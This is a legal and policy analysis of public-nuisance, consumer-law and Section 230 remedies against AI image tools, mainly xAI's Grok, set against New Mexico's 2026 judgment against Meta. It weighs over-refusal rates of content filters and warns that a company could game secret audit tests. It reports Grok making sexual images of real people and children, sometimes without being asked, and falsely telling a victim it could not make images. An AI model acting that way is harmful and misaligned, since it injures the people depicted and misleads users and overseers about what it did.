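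A pharmacy's limit separates ordinary quantities of a legal drug from suspicious ones. No quantity of sexual edits made without the person's consent is acceptable, so the limit would be zero. The provider cannot tell from a photograph whether the person consented, so the simplest rule would be to refuse all sexual edits of real people, including performers' edits of themselves. A court could soften this rule by letting adults verify their identity and edit their own pictures. The rule would also have to comply with free speech law. For nudify services, a separate order to close the service would make more sense.

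Any filter will also refuse some lawful requests that have nothing to do with sex. Suppose a provider receives 10 million lawful requests and 100,000 abusive ones a day, and its filter refuses 0.5% of the lawful requests and 95% of the abusive ones. Each day it would refuse 50,000 lawful requests and 95,000 abusive ones, and let 5,000 abusive ones through. About a third of its refusals would be mistakes.

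If most abusers then give up and abusive requests fall to 10,000 a day, the filter stops 9,500 of them and still wrongly refuses 50,000 lawful requests. Mistakes now make up 84% of its refusals, although its accuracy has not changed. The total number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of success, as the number of canceled pharmacy orders was. Reporting every refused user to the police would also be wrong. A better rule would require a human reviewer to examine an account after repeated attempts, while the provider continued to report apparent CSAM, as federal law already requires.

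Most of the fifty thousand wrong refusals would leave the user without a picture or make them spend a few minutes rewording a request. A patient who goes without buprenorphine can relapse and die. A court could therefore reasonably accept many more mistakes from an image filter than from a limit on medicines, and it could reduce them by defining the duty narrowly. If only a million of the lawful requests involve photographs of people, and the provider filters only those, the same error rate gives 5,000 wrong refusals a day. Missed abuse matters more than wrong refusals. If 5,000 abusive requests succeeded each day, the provider would take a year to match Conger and colleagues' estimate for Grok's nine-day peak.

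The equivalent of the opioid distributors' clearinghouse would be a shared list of fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from images. Similar copies of a picture produce similar codes, so a company can recognize a known picture without storing it. StopNCII, run by a British charity, already lets adults create codes on their own devices and shares the codes with participating platforms. NCMEC runs a similar service for pictures of minors.

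A court could require the provider to add codes for any abusive pictures it finds among its own output to a shared list. The provider has the original file, so it could do this before the victim knew the picture existed. Social networks could then block copies, and image generators could refuse to alter them further. This would have been useful in the Grok episode. However, it would not stop a new picture that has no code yet, and heavy editing can defeat the match. Nobody can turn a code back into a picture to check whether it belongs on the list, so someone whose lawful picture is blocked would need a way to have a person review it.

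The auditor would need two sets of test requests, one abusive and one lawful. Suppose a court allows at most 1% of abusive requests to succeed. If the auditor tries 300 and none succeeds, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate for requests of that kind is below 1%. Abusers keep inventing new wordings, so the auditor would have to change the tests regularly. It would also have to keep them secret from the company, which could otherwise train its filter to pass the tests without blocking much else. The rule itself should be public, unlike the pharmacies' limits, so that users know why the provider refused their requests.

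The tests would also have to cover every way of reaching the model, including separate websites and apps like those the January restrictions on X left open. Testing requests for abuse images of children needs special care, because a request that gets past the filter could produce illegal material. The provider could disconnect the image generator and let the auditor send these requests to the filter, which would show whether the filter blocks them.

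The distributors' enforcement process, a five-month exchange of notices and plans, would be far too slow, since the worst of the Grok episode lasted nine days. A court could instead set a trigger in advance. If the auditor found that more than 1% of abusive requests succeeded, for example, the provider would have to switch off edits of photographs of people within 24 hours and keep them off until it passed a new test. The company could show that it had complied, and the judge would not have to decide during an emergency what response was reasonable.

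Ten years is also a long time for an order about AI, since companies now replace their models within months. An order that named one version of Grok could soon be obsolete, so the order should cover every image service the provider offers. The distributors' terms similarly extend to drug distribution businesses that the companies buy later, and they require the companies to review the list of the most frequently misused drugs every year. A court could likewise require the auditor to update its tests annually and keep the auditor in place for the whole term.

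## The 2026 New Mexico judgment against Meta

The closest precedent for such an order is a judgment against Meta on 6 August 2026. Bryan Biedscheid, chief judge of the state trial court in Santa Fe, ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance by damaging children's mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund and, for five years, to change how both services treat New Mexico users under 18. His reasons are in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

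### A jury first, then a judge

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued in December 2023, and Biedscheid divided the case into two trials. In the first, which ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. Biedscheid kept most evidence of harm to the state as a whole out of that trial to avoid confusing the jurors.

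To count violations, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly told them of the risks. They estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

Virginia's suit over Grok raises the same counting problem. The New Mexico jury counted misled users. That method would suit a claim that xAI had deceived its customers about Grok's safety, but many women in Grok's pictures may never have used the tool. A state seeking a penalty for each of them would have to persuade a court to count differently. Penalties can far exceed the cost of a clean-up. In October 2026, a judge in a separate case ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

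The second trial, from 4 to 22 May, dealt with public nuisance. Abatement is an equitable remedy, so Biedscheid decided this part without a jury, using evidence from both trials.

### Pollution from a factory

Meta itself compared its case to that of a factory whose smoke harms the people who live nearby, and the comparison shaped the judgment. Its lawyers argued that a court may make the factory's owner stop the smoke and remedy the harm already done, but should not close the factory, interfere with what it makes, or charge the owner for years of health care unrelated to the smoke.

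Biedscheid accepted the comparison and applied it to Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. In a footnote, he admitted that the comparison might not last as well as a Kentucky court's 1934 comparison of natural gas to migrating wild animals.

Meta also argued that no public right was at stake because its platforms are private services and a child's depression or sextortion (blackmail, usually with nude images) is an individual injury. Biedscheid replied that the harm spreads beyond the platforms, as smoke does, and reaches schools, hospitals and the police.

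The state called witnesses from schools, health care and law enforcement. An assistant principal in Albuquerque described a sexually exploited girl who stayed in the bathroom instead of going to class. A psychiatrist said that children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways until a bed became free. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that his officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected abuse in New Mexico, because nobody at Meta had looked at the files. He called most of Meta's reports "junk tips".

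Biedscheid treated crowded hospitals and crime as much of what made the harm public, whereas Justice Killough, in Maryland's opioid case, treated them as indirect effects that did not make a harm public. The weakness of Biedscheid's view is that almost any widespread injury burdens public hospitals, so his reasoning could also support the suits against brewers and phone makers that worried the Illinois court.

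Biedscheid's conclusion was easier to reach under New Mexico law than it would have been in Rhode Island. A state statute covers anything "injurious to public health, safety, morals or welfare" that affects any number of citizens, and the courts do not require it to affect everybody. He therefore held that Meta had created a nuisance even apart from the burden on public services. He relied on a 1940 case in which the New Mexico Supreme Court considered an untrained man practicing medicine a danger to the whole community, although he treated patients one at a time.

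### Proof that Meta contributed

Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any mental health problem. The two figures imply that about half of all children that age had a mental health problem, so Ward was using a broad definition.

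These estimates are open to doubt because Ward adjusted only for influences that the survey recorded, and a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media makes children unhappy or unhappy children use more of it. The estimates also cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Meta's experts said that research had not established a causal effect. Biedscheid thought they had looked at too little of the evidence and preferred to weigh surveys, experiments, clinical experience and Meta's internal documents together.

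The evidence on sexual exploitation was more specific to Meta. In a June 2019 document about tests on Instagram, staff reported that teenagers owned 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. A state suing over an image generator would want similar documents showing what the company had measured and when.

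Meta argued that other companies were responsible too. A 2024 survey found that 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok, and New Mexico's own representative said that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion. Biedscheid followed the California lead paint ruling, *ConAgra*, and held that a company is liable if it was a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if others contributed. School officials had told him that Instagram caused them the most trouble. He also rejected the argument that New Mexico's children were already vulnerable because of abuse and violence, since a company is responsible for the harm it causes even when its victims were vulnerable to begin with.

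However, whereas the California court had made each paint maker liable for the whole fund, Biedscheid did not do the same to Meta. Meta, like the paint makers, had offered no basis for dividing the cost, but he still reduced its payment to reflect the harm done by other companies.

### How $3.7 billion became $567 million

The state's child welfare expert, Dana Weiner, designed a 15-year plan that would cost about $3.7 billion. An economist for Meta testified that $27 million would be enough and called the state's proposal "a spending plan", according to Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*.

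After the trial, Torrez cut his request to $953 million, which he described as Meta's "equitable share" of the total, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*. That is about 26% of the state's original $3.7 billion request. The judge's award is 85% below the original request and 40% below the reduced one.

Biedscheid limited the spending to five years because a longer plan would involve treating harms that do not exist yet. He also reduced the amounts by excluding the cost of whole new hospitals or clinics, adjusting for Meta's market share, and assuming that most public awareness and administrative work would come early.

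The five-year limit is the only change that outsiders can price even roughly. If the $3.7 billion were spread evenly, five years would cost about $1.2 billion, and the other reductions would account for the remaining $670 million or so. That second figure is a rough estimate, since a program that opens new services does not spend the same amount every year. Biedscheid gave no percentage for Meta's share and did not value each cut.

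The award is also larger than the state's own method would produce, which is about $320 million (26% of $1.2 billion). Biedscheid awarded $113 million a year for five years, whereas Torrez's final request came to only $64 million a year for 15 years. Perhaps the plan's costs were concentrated in its early years, or perhaps Biedscheid gave Meta a larger share than the state had. He wrote that he began with the cost estimate in the state's final filing, but he showed no calculation. Judge Fletcher-Hill in Baltimore explained how he reached 19.92%, so the parties could dispute each step. Meta could reasonably complain that it cannot do the same here.

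Nearly three-quarters of the money is for treatment.

| Part of the fund | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million | 74% |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | 16% |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | 6% |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million | 3% |
| Running and evaluating the program | $9 million | 2% |

Unlike Fletcher-Hill, Biedscheid made no deduction for treatment that Medicaid covers, and he called treatment a necessary part of dealing with harm to mental health. His ruling therefore supports including counseling for victims of AI-generated abuse imagery in an abatement remedy.

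Spending the money within five years may be difficult. Treatment alone is allotted $84 million a year, and the state's own witnesses said that New Mexico lacks psychiatrists, social workers and almost every other kind of provider. Weiner had asked for 15 years partly to allow time to train providers. The five-year limit follows from the legal rule that abatement deals with present harm, but building a workforce takes longer. The same shortage has already slowed the state's opioid spending. Biedscheid left the rules for running the fund to later orders.

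### What Section 230 allowed

Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from the whole claim. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Biedscheid had already rejected that defense in May 2024, and he rejected it again in the judgment. His test was whether the duty that a company broke comes from its role as a publisher of other people's information. Torrez had planned for this defense by suing Meta over the design of its products, not as a publisher, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing for legislators.

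No binding New Mexico decision settled the point, so Biedscheid relied on courts elsewhere. Nevada's Supreme Court had let a claim over TikTok's addictive features go ahead. A federal appeals court had allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and, the plaintiffs said, encouraged dangerous behavior. Another federal appeals court had treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a challenge from a recommended video.

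Section 230 mattered again when Biedscheid chose the remedies. He agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms help make the platforms hard for teenagers to leave. But these features determine how users see other people's posts, so he thought orders to change them could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He did restrict notifications and like counts, which are less closely tied to the posts themselves.

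The table shows his main decisions.

| Measure | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of reports of new CSAM involving New Mexico users before they go to NCMEC | Ordered | Unreviewed reports waste police time |
| Human review of users' reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours | Ordered | Part of the remedy for exploitation |
| No romantic or sexualized chatbot exchanges with minors, or by adults about minors | Ordered | Users predictably misuse chatbots |
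| Detection of new CSAM at least 5% better after five years | Ordered | Police and NCMEC have limited resources |
| No notifications at night or in school hours, with some exceptions; like counts hidden by default | Ordered | Little connection to the content of posts |
| Changes to recommendation algorithms | Refused | Section 230, free speech and vague requests |
| An end to infinite scroll and autoplay | Refused | Section 230, free speech and unfairness to one company |
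| Strict age checks | Refused | Children's privacy law; users would move to rivals |
| An end to encryption on Facebook | Refused | Few teenage users there; benefits to everyone else |
| An independent monitor | Refused for now | No clear standard for it to apply |

Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, yet he ordered only measures that Meta had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts companies from collecting data about children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Federal Trade Commission said in early 2026 that it would sometimes not enforce this rule when companies collect data to check ages, but Biedscheid noted that the agency could reverse that policy. He also thought strict checks would send teenagers to rivals that he had no power over.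 Meta must improve its software for estimating age, ask suspected under-13s for proof of age, and mark their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days.

End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which prevents Meta from scanning them for abuse. Meta had already stopped offering it on Instagram, and Biedscheid ordered the company to keep it off. He left WhatsApp out altogether because it does not recommend strangers or content.

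The judge found that the most serious exploitation came from algorithms recommending adults and adolescents to each other. Meta therefore may not recommend an under-18's account to an adult with no connection to it, and such adults may not message minors. These rules limit one result of the algorithm without specifying how Meta must rank posts. To address the broader problem of overuse, he ordered risk disclosures and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, across both services for users under 18.

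The target for detecting new CSAM is weak. The state wanted a 99% detection rate, according to TechYes' *Meta new mexico public nuisance injunctive relief* (2026). If Meta now detects 60% of new abuse images, the order's 5% improvement could mean 63% or 65%, depending on the reading, so more than a third would still go undetected. Meta also reports its own starting figure, and no company can directly count the images it missed.

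Biedscheid rejected the state's request for a monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. He said a factory monitor checks known pollutants against set limits, while the state wanted its monitor to choose both the pollutants and the limits. Meta must file a public progress report every six months, and the state can return to court if the company falls short. Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor if one requirement causes frequent disputes.

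Later that month, Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general for up to $18 billion over ten years, subject to court approval, and agreed to terms that Biedscheid had not imposed. The deal includes an independent auditor for five years and a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). But Torrez complained that it does not directly ban sexualized chatbot exchanges with minors. A settlement can include supervision that a judge would hesitate to impose while leaving out a rule that a state might win at trial.

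### Meta's objections and the appeal

Meta called the state's case an "extraordinary expansion" of public nuisance law, according to Bowling. Its lawyers wrote that most teenagers use its apps without ill effects, and that the proposed fund was like making a factory that had polluted a lake pay for every cancer patient's treatment for 15 years. Meta also said it had introduced 13 safety measures in the past year. It objected that Torrez had changed his requests after the trial, denying it a fair chance to respond. The state answered that it had followed the judge's guidance, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case* (2026).

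Some of these arguments succeeded. Biedscheid rejected the 15-year plan for nearly the reason that Meta gave, and he adopted many of its proposals on age and overuse. The amount is unlikely to trouble the company. With the jury's penalties, the total is $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* puts at about $60 billion.

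Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order's five-year term began on the day of the judgment, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment, which would delay the order's end.

The fund is vulnerable on appeal because Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case in which a court had created one. He relied on *ConAgra* and on the federal appeals court's decision in the Huntington opioid case. He also cited a 1974 New Mexico decision that upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to install water lines and connect customers for free after its sewage plant contaminated the groundwater. That decision shows that a polluter may have to spend money to repair harm, but Hobbs was doing the work itself. Federal courts have also interpreted New Mexico's nuisance statute as not allowing damages.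 If a higher court considers treatment a form of compensation, it could remove most of the fund.

Meta is also likely to dispute that a public right is at stake, as the defendant did in Oklahoma's opioid case. New Mexico's broad statute gives Torrez a better chance than Oklahoma had, but the judgment is one trial court's decision and does not bind judges in other states.

### Applying the judgment to AI-generated images

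The chatbot order is the part of the judgment most like an order against an image generator. Meta had spent much of both trials describing how hard teenagers work to get around its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. Biedscheid held that such misuse was foreseeable. The same reasoning would make it hard for xAI to claim it had not expected people to ask Grok for sexual pictures of others, especially once the pictures had begun to spread.

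Biedscheid did not discuss Section 230 when he restricted the chatbots, although he had discussed it at length when he addressed the algorithms. A likely explanation is that a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own model, while the algorithms arrange posts by other people. He did not give this reason, which limits the order's value as a precedent for Grok.

The wording is a poor model, however, because Meta must "prohibit and prevent" these exchanges with no allowance for mistakes. The state could claim that a single missed conversation violates the order. An order against an image generator could avoid that problem by setting a maximum failure rate, tested by an auditor. This would also answer Biedscheid's objection to a monitor, because the auditor would measure one known kind of output against a limit that the court had already set.

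A state could also adapt the evidence about public services. Principals could describe the time they spend on fake nudes, and police could count the warrants and hours each case requires. The rule on human review would be useful too, because many AI-linked reports to NCMEC do not show how anyone used AI. A person who looked at each file before sending it could often supply some of the missing detail.

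Some of Biedscheid's rules already cover fake nudes of children. Meta must prevent New Mexico users under 18 from sending or receiving nude images that it identifies as breaking its policies, whether photographed or computer-generated. This should help most on Instagram, where Meta can scan private messages. It would not help if classmates shared the images on Snapchat or WhatsApp.

The concern about binding only one company would carry less weight in an image case. Biedscheid was protecting Meta from losing users over lawful features that its rivals also offer. He showed no such concern about sexualized chatbots, and xAI would have little basis for claiming a competitive right to undress people in images because nudify services do it. But his point about futility would still apply, since users could turn to those services if Grok refused them.

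The size of Meta's fund is a poor guide to what a state could win over abuse images. New Mexico has about 0.6% of the American population, so roughly 135,000 of its residents are probably aged 13 to 17. The fund comes to about $840 a year for each of them. It is that large because it pays for treating depression, anxiety and eating disorders as well as the effects of exploitation. The illustrative image program cost $10 a year per teenager, so New Mexico would need $1.35 million a year for one like it, or less than $7 million over five years.

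Biedscheid's findings are also almost entirely about children. Most of the people in the Grok pictures were women, and a state acting for them could not rely on the evidence about developing brains or on his orders for users under 18. It would have to show that sexual pictures of adults burden public services or, failing that, argue that the pictures drive women off social networks.

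## The lawsuits over AI-generated abuse imagery and the defences they face

As of early December 2026, no city or state appears to have brought a public nuisance claim over AI-generated abuse imagery. Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon have sued over Grok under consumer protection law instead. Two groups of people who appear in the images have filed proposed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Both groups plead public nuisance and product defect.

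| Who sued | Filed in 2026 | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom Grok depicted without consent | 23 January | Public nuisance, product defect, negligence, privacy, defamation and others | Damages, an injunction and abatement |
| Teenagers and women whose childhood photos users altered | 16 March | Public nuisance, product defect, laws on CSAM and trafficking, and others | Damages, surrender of profits and an injunction |
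| Baltimore | 24 March | City consumer protection ordinance | Penalties, an injunction, restitution and surrender of profits |
| Virginia and Oregon (separate suits) | 23 November | State consumer protection statutes | Penalties, an injunction and surrender of profits |

Judges have so far ruled only on preliminary matters, such as which court should hear a case. None appears to have decided whether a nuisance claim over these images can succeed, or whether Section 230 protects xAI.

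### The people in the pictures

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for harassment in New York on 15 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI did not remove the images when she asked.

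The first class action began after a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next morning she found that Grok had turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly. According to Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), the complaint her lawyers filed, she reported the picture several times a day. X took it down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it could not make images. She lost about five hours' pay, far less than a federal lawsuit would cost, so her lawyers want to represent everyone in the country whom Grok depicted in this way.

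Three more people have joined her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). One is a New Jersey man whose shirtless photograph Grok altered. Another alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual pictures from her childhood photographs. Those pictures never appeared on X, which makes them harder to describe as an injury to the public.

Their lawyers lead with a product defect claim. Broadly, a product's design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits and the maker could have used a safer design. The lawyers list precautions that they say other companies take and xAI did not: removing sexual images from the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, blocking suspicious requests, and checking each finished picture before anyone sees it.

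There is some support for the plaintiffs' claim about the industry standard. NPR found in July that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused the request "put her in a bikini", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). But NPR also reported that both companies had updated their tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. xAI could argue that the industry standard at the time was looser than the plaintiffs claim.

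Three Tennessee teenagers filed the second class action. One learned from an anonymous Instagram message that somebody was sharing sexual pictures of her on Discord, a chat service. She recognized a photograph from a school dance, and police later arrested someone she had trusted with her photos, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). The pictures are now in NCMEC's database, so the teenagers will receive notices, possibly for the rest of their lives, whenever a criminal investigation finds copies.

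In July two more women joined. One, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. The company allegedly sent NCMEC one tip about him, without any of the images, and did not supply his internet address when officials asked for it.

The plaintiffs also added Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that an app on the Tennessee perpetrator's phone relied on the company's model, so their case against it is less direct. Their lawyer, Annika Martin, says the company restricted sexual content in one version, found that users disliked the restrictions, and loosened them in later versions. Stability AI told NPR that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that it does not prioritize safety is "categorically wrong."

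Two Arkansas families also sued xAI in July over pictures of daughters under 15, and a British member of parliament has sued over fake images of herself. Another class action alleges that xAI trained Grok further on abusive pictures the chatbot had made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

xAI has lost its preliminary motions in the January class action. Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI then asked him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, or to move it to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue. It said that three plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms. Pitts refused both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker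 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### What a private plaintiff must show

A private person who sues over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury, such as that of a rider who falls into a trench dug across a public road. The rule leaves wrongs against the whole public to public officials and protects a defendant from thousands of suits over the same blocked road.

The plaintiffs in the January class action should satisfy this rule fairly easily. Berger Montague argues that Grok harmed the public by spreading sexual deepfakes, and that the people shown in them also lost work, reputation and privacy. Other X users did not suffer these losses.

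It is harder to identify what the public lost. The firm derives a public right to be free of such pictures from rights to peace, privacy, comfort, and health and safety. It argues that anyone's photograph could be used next and that the pictures make sexual abuse seem normal. The first argument is better, because the risk does extend to anyone with a photograph online. But the injuries the complaint describes in detail are all to individuals. The more it stresses them, the more the case looks like the fifty landowners' private claims over the stream.

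The nuisance claim may also add little to the others. Martin told NPR that her clients pleaded it because they want safeguards that protect "an entire generation of children", but a judge who accepted the product or unfair competition claims could order safeguards too. A nuisance claim could also produce an abatement fund, but Berger Montague asks for abatement partly to "compensate for past harms", which the California lead paint ruling excluded from abatement.

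Congress could give victims a simpler claim that would not require them to show interference with a public right. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit AI images made without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

### Why governments chose consumer law

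Baltimore's lawyers wrote that they wanted to "prevent and abate" the consequences of Grok's pictures for public health and safety. That is the language of public nuisance, but they sued under the city's consumer protection ordinance. They had good reason to avoid a nuisance claim. In the same month, Maryland's highest court rejected Anne Arundel County's nuisance claim over opioids, and in April it threw out Baltimore's own opioid verdict.

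Consumer law avoids most of the problems that defeated the lead paint and opioid suits because the central issue is what the company told the public. A government does not have to show a public right or that the company controlled the harm when it occurred. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city alleges that X told users it banned sexual content made without consent while Grok was producing it. Virginia makes a similar claim about X's January statement that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. According to Rankin, the state says users could still make such pictures on Grok's separate website and app.

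Under these statutes, a state also does not have to estimate the cost of counseling or image removal, as it would for an abatement fund, because the legislature has already set a maximum sum for each violation.

A remedy for deception may do little about the pictures, because a company that has made false promises about its safeguards can stop deceiving people by withdrawing the promises. Baltimore tries to avoid this problem by also calling the conduct unfair, which could let a judge order changes to Grok itself. Virginia wants the companies to give up their gains from the violations, which would remove some of the incentive to commit them.

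### How penalties grow

New Mexico's privacy case against Meta shows how large a total per-violation penalties can reach. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its executives, about matters such as privacy and hate speech, had misled people. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the jury then multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have seen them, which gave about 43.9 million violations.

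State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, or about $219.5 billion in total. Judge Francis Mathew said the violations justified that maximum but cut the total to $25 billion, about $570 per violation, as Hendricks (2026) explains in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. The $25 billion is almost $12,000 for every resident of New Mexico, and interest adds 15% a year until Meta pays.

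Meta can dispute the count. It averages nearly 1.7 million people per statement, although the state had only 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. People joining and leaving over the more than 11 years the statements covered could explain some of the gap. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, thinks the weakest point on appeal is that the state did not have to prove that any particular person saw a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspects double counting and asked how many times the same company could deceive one person. Meta can also argue that the penalty is an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

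The possible penalty in Virginia's suit varies widely because no court has settled how to count violations. If releasing Grok's image tool was one violation, the maximum is $2,500. Counting each of the 18,000 pictures of Virginians assumed earlier gives $45 million. If X instead made five misleading statements about Grok while a million Virginians used X, New Mexico's method would give five million violations and $12.5 billion. SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

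New Mexico has won three awards against Meta this year, and only the smaller nuisance award has to pay for services:

| Award | How the court set it | Amount | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety penalty | $5,000 for each of 75,000 young people | $375 million | School construction and other building projects |
| Child safety abatement fund | Cost of five years of services | $567 million | Treatment, screening and prevention |
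| Privacy penalty | About $570 for each of 43.9 million violations | $25 billion | School construction and other building projects |

Torrez told reporters that the state constitution dedicates the penalties to building projects. The privacy award is 44 times the size of the abatement fund, but none of it has to be spent on helping people whose data Meta mishandled.

In Minnesota, one man made fake nudes of more than 80 women he knew, using photographs from sources such as a private Facebook account. One of the women, Megan Hurley, told legislators that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify and notify the others. An abatement fund could pay staff to identify and notify victims. A legislature could also spend penalty money on this work, but the consumer statutes don't require it to.

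Governments can seek both remedies, as New Mexico did in its child safety case. Virginia and Oregon could have done the same with Grok, but they would have had to prove a public right in states where nobody has tested the claim against an AI company.

### Section 230 and a picture the model made

Section 230 does not protect a service that is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content at issue.

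Courts often look to a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a website for people seeking shared housing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. It held that the site had no protection for making users answer questions about matters such as their sexual orientation, which could help landlords discriminate illegally. The site did have protection for whatever users chose to write in a blank box.

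A user who asks Grok to undress a woman supplies a photograph and a short request. The photograph is usually harmless, and the harmful part is the body that Grok adds. The argument that Grok creates the harmful part is even stronger when nobody asks for nudity. Berger Montague describes a reporter who tested Grok's video tool in August 2025 by requesting clips of Taylor Swift, and who received topless videos without asking Grok to remove Swift's clothes.

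xAI can reply that the user decides what the picture will show, as with any photo editor. Adobe does not become the author of a fake nude that somebody makes in Photoshop. The comparison is weak, though, because a Photoshop user has to find or draw the body, while a Grok user types a few words and the model makes every visual choice. Roommates.com did far less to produce the unlawful content than Grok does, so the plaintiffs probably have the better argument.

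Baltimore and Minnesota have undermined each other by disagreeing about whether Grok creates the images. Baltimore alleges that Grok "functions as the creator" of them. In a separate case, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has argued that Grok's image tool only helps users make content, because he wants to show that xAI has no free speech rights at stake. A defense lawyer in Baltimore could quote Minnesota's brief. But xAI has a similar problem, because its own defenses conflict. If the pictures belong to its users, Section 230 may protect it, but any speech rights belong mainly to the users. If the pictures are xAI's own expression, it has a stronger free speech claim but almost no Section 230 defense.

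Section 230 can also bar claims brought under consumer law. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried scam apps. He held that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Other people had made those apps, whereas Grok made the pictures and posted many of them from its own account. A claim against X for hosting pictures that users made elsewhere would be much closer to the Google case.

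A company that loses a Section 230 defense in California's federal courts may have to defend the suit for years before it can appeal that ruling. In August, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from such rulings in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). Both class actions against xAI are in the same circuit. If the judges reject xAI's Section 230 defense, the company would probably have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps face a trial, before it could appeal, which would give it a reason to settle.

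### What free speech law protects

The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, including much that is sexual or offensive. How far it protects an AI-generated sexual image depends mainly on who the image shows.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, largely because making the images harms the children in them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court relied on the same reasoning to strike down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, such as computer-generated images of children who did not exist. But it left in place a separate ban on altering innocent photographs of real children to look sexual, observing that such pictures affect real children's interests.

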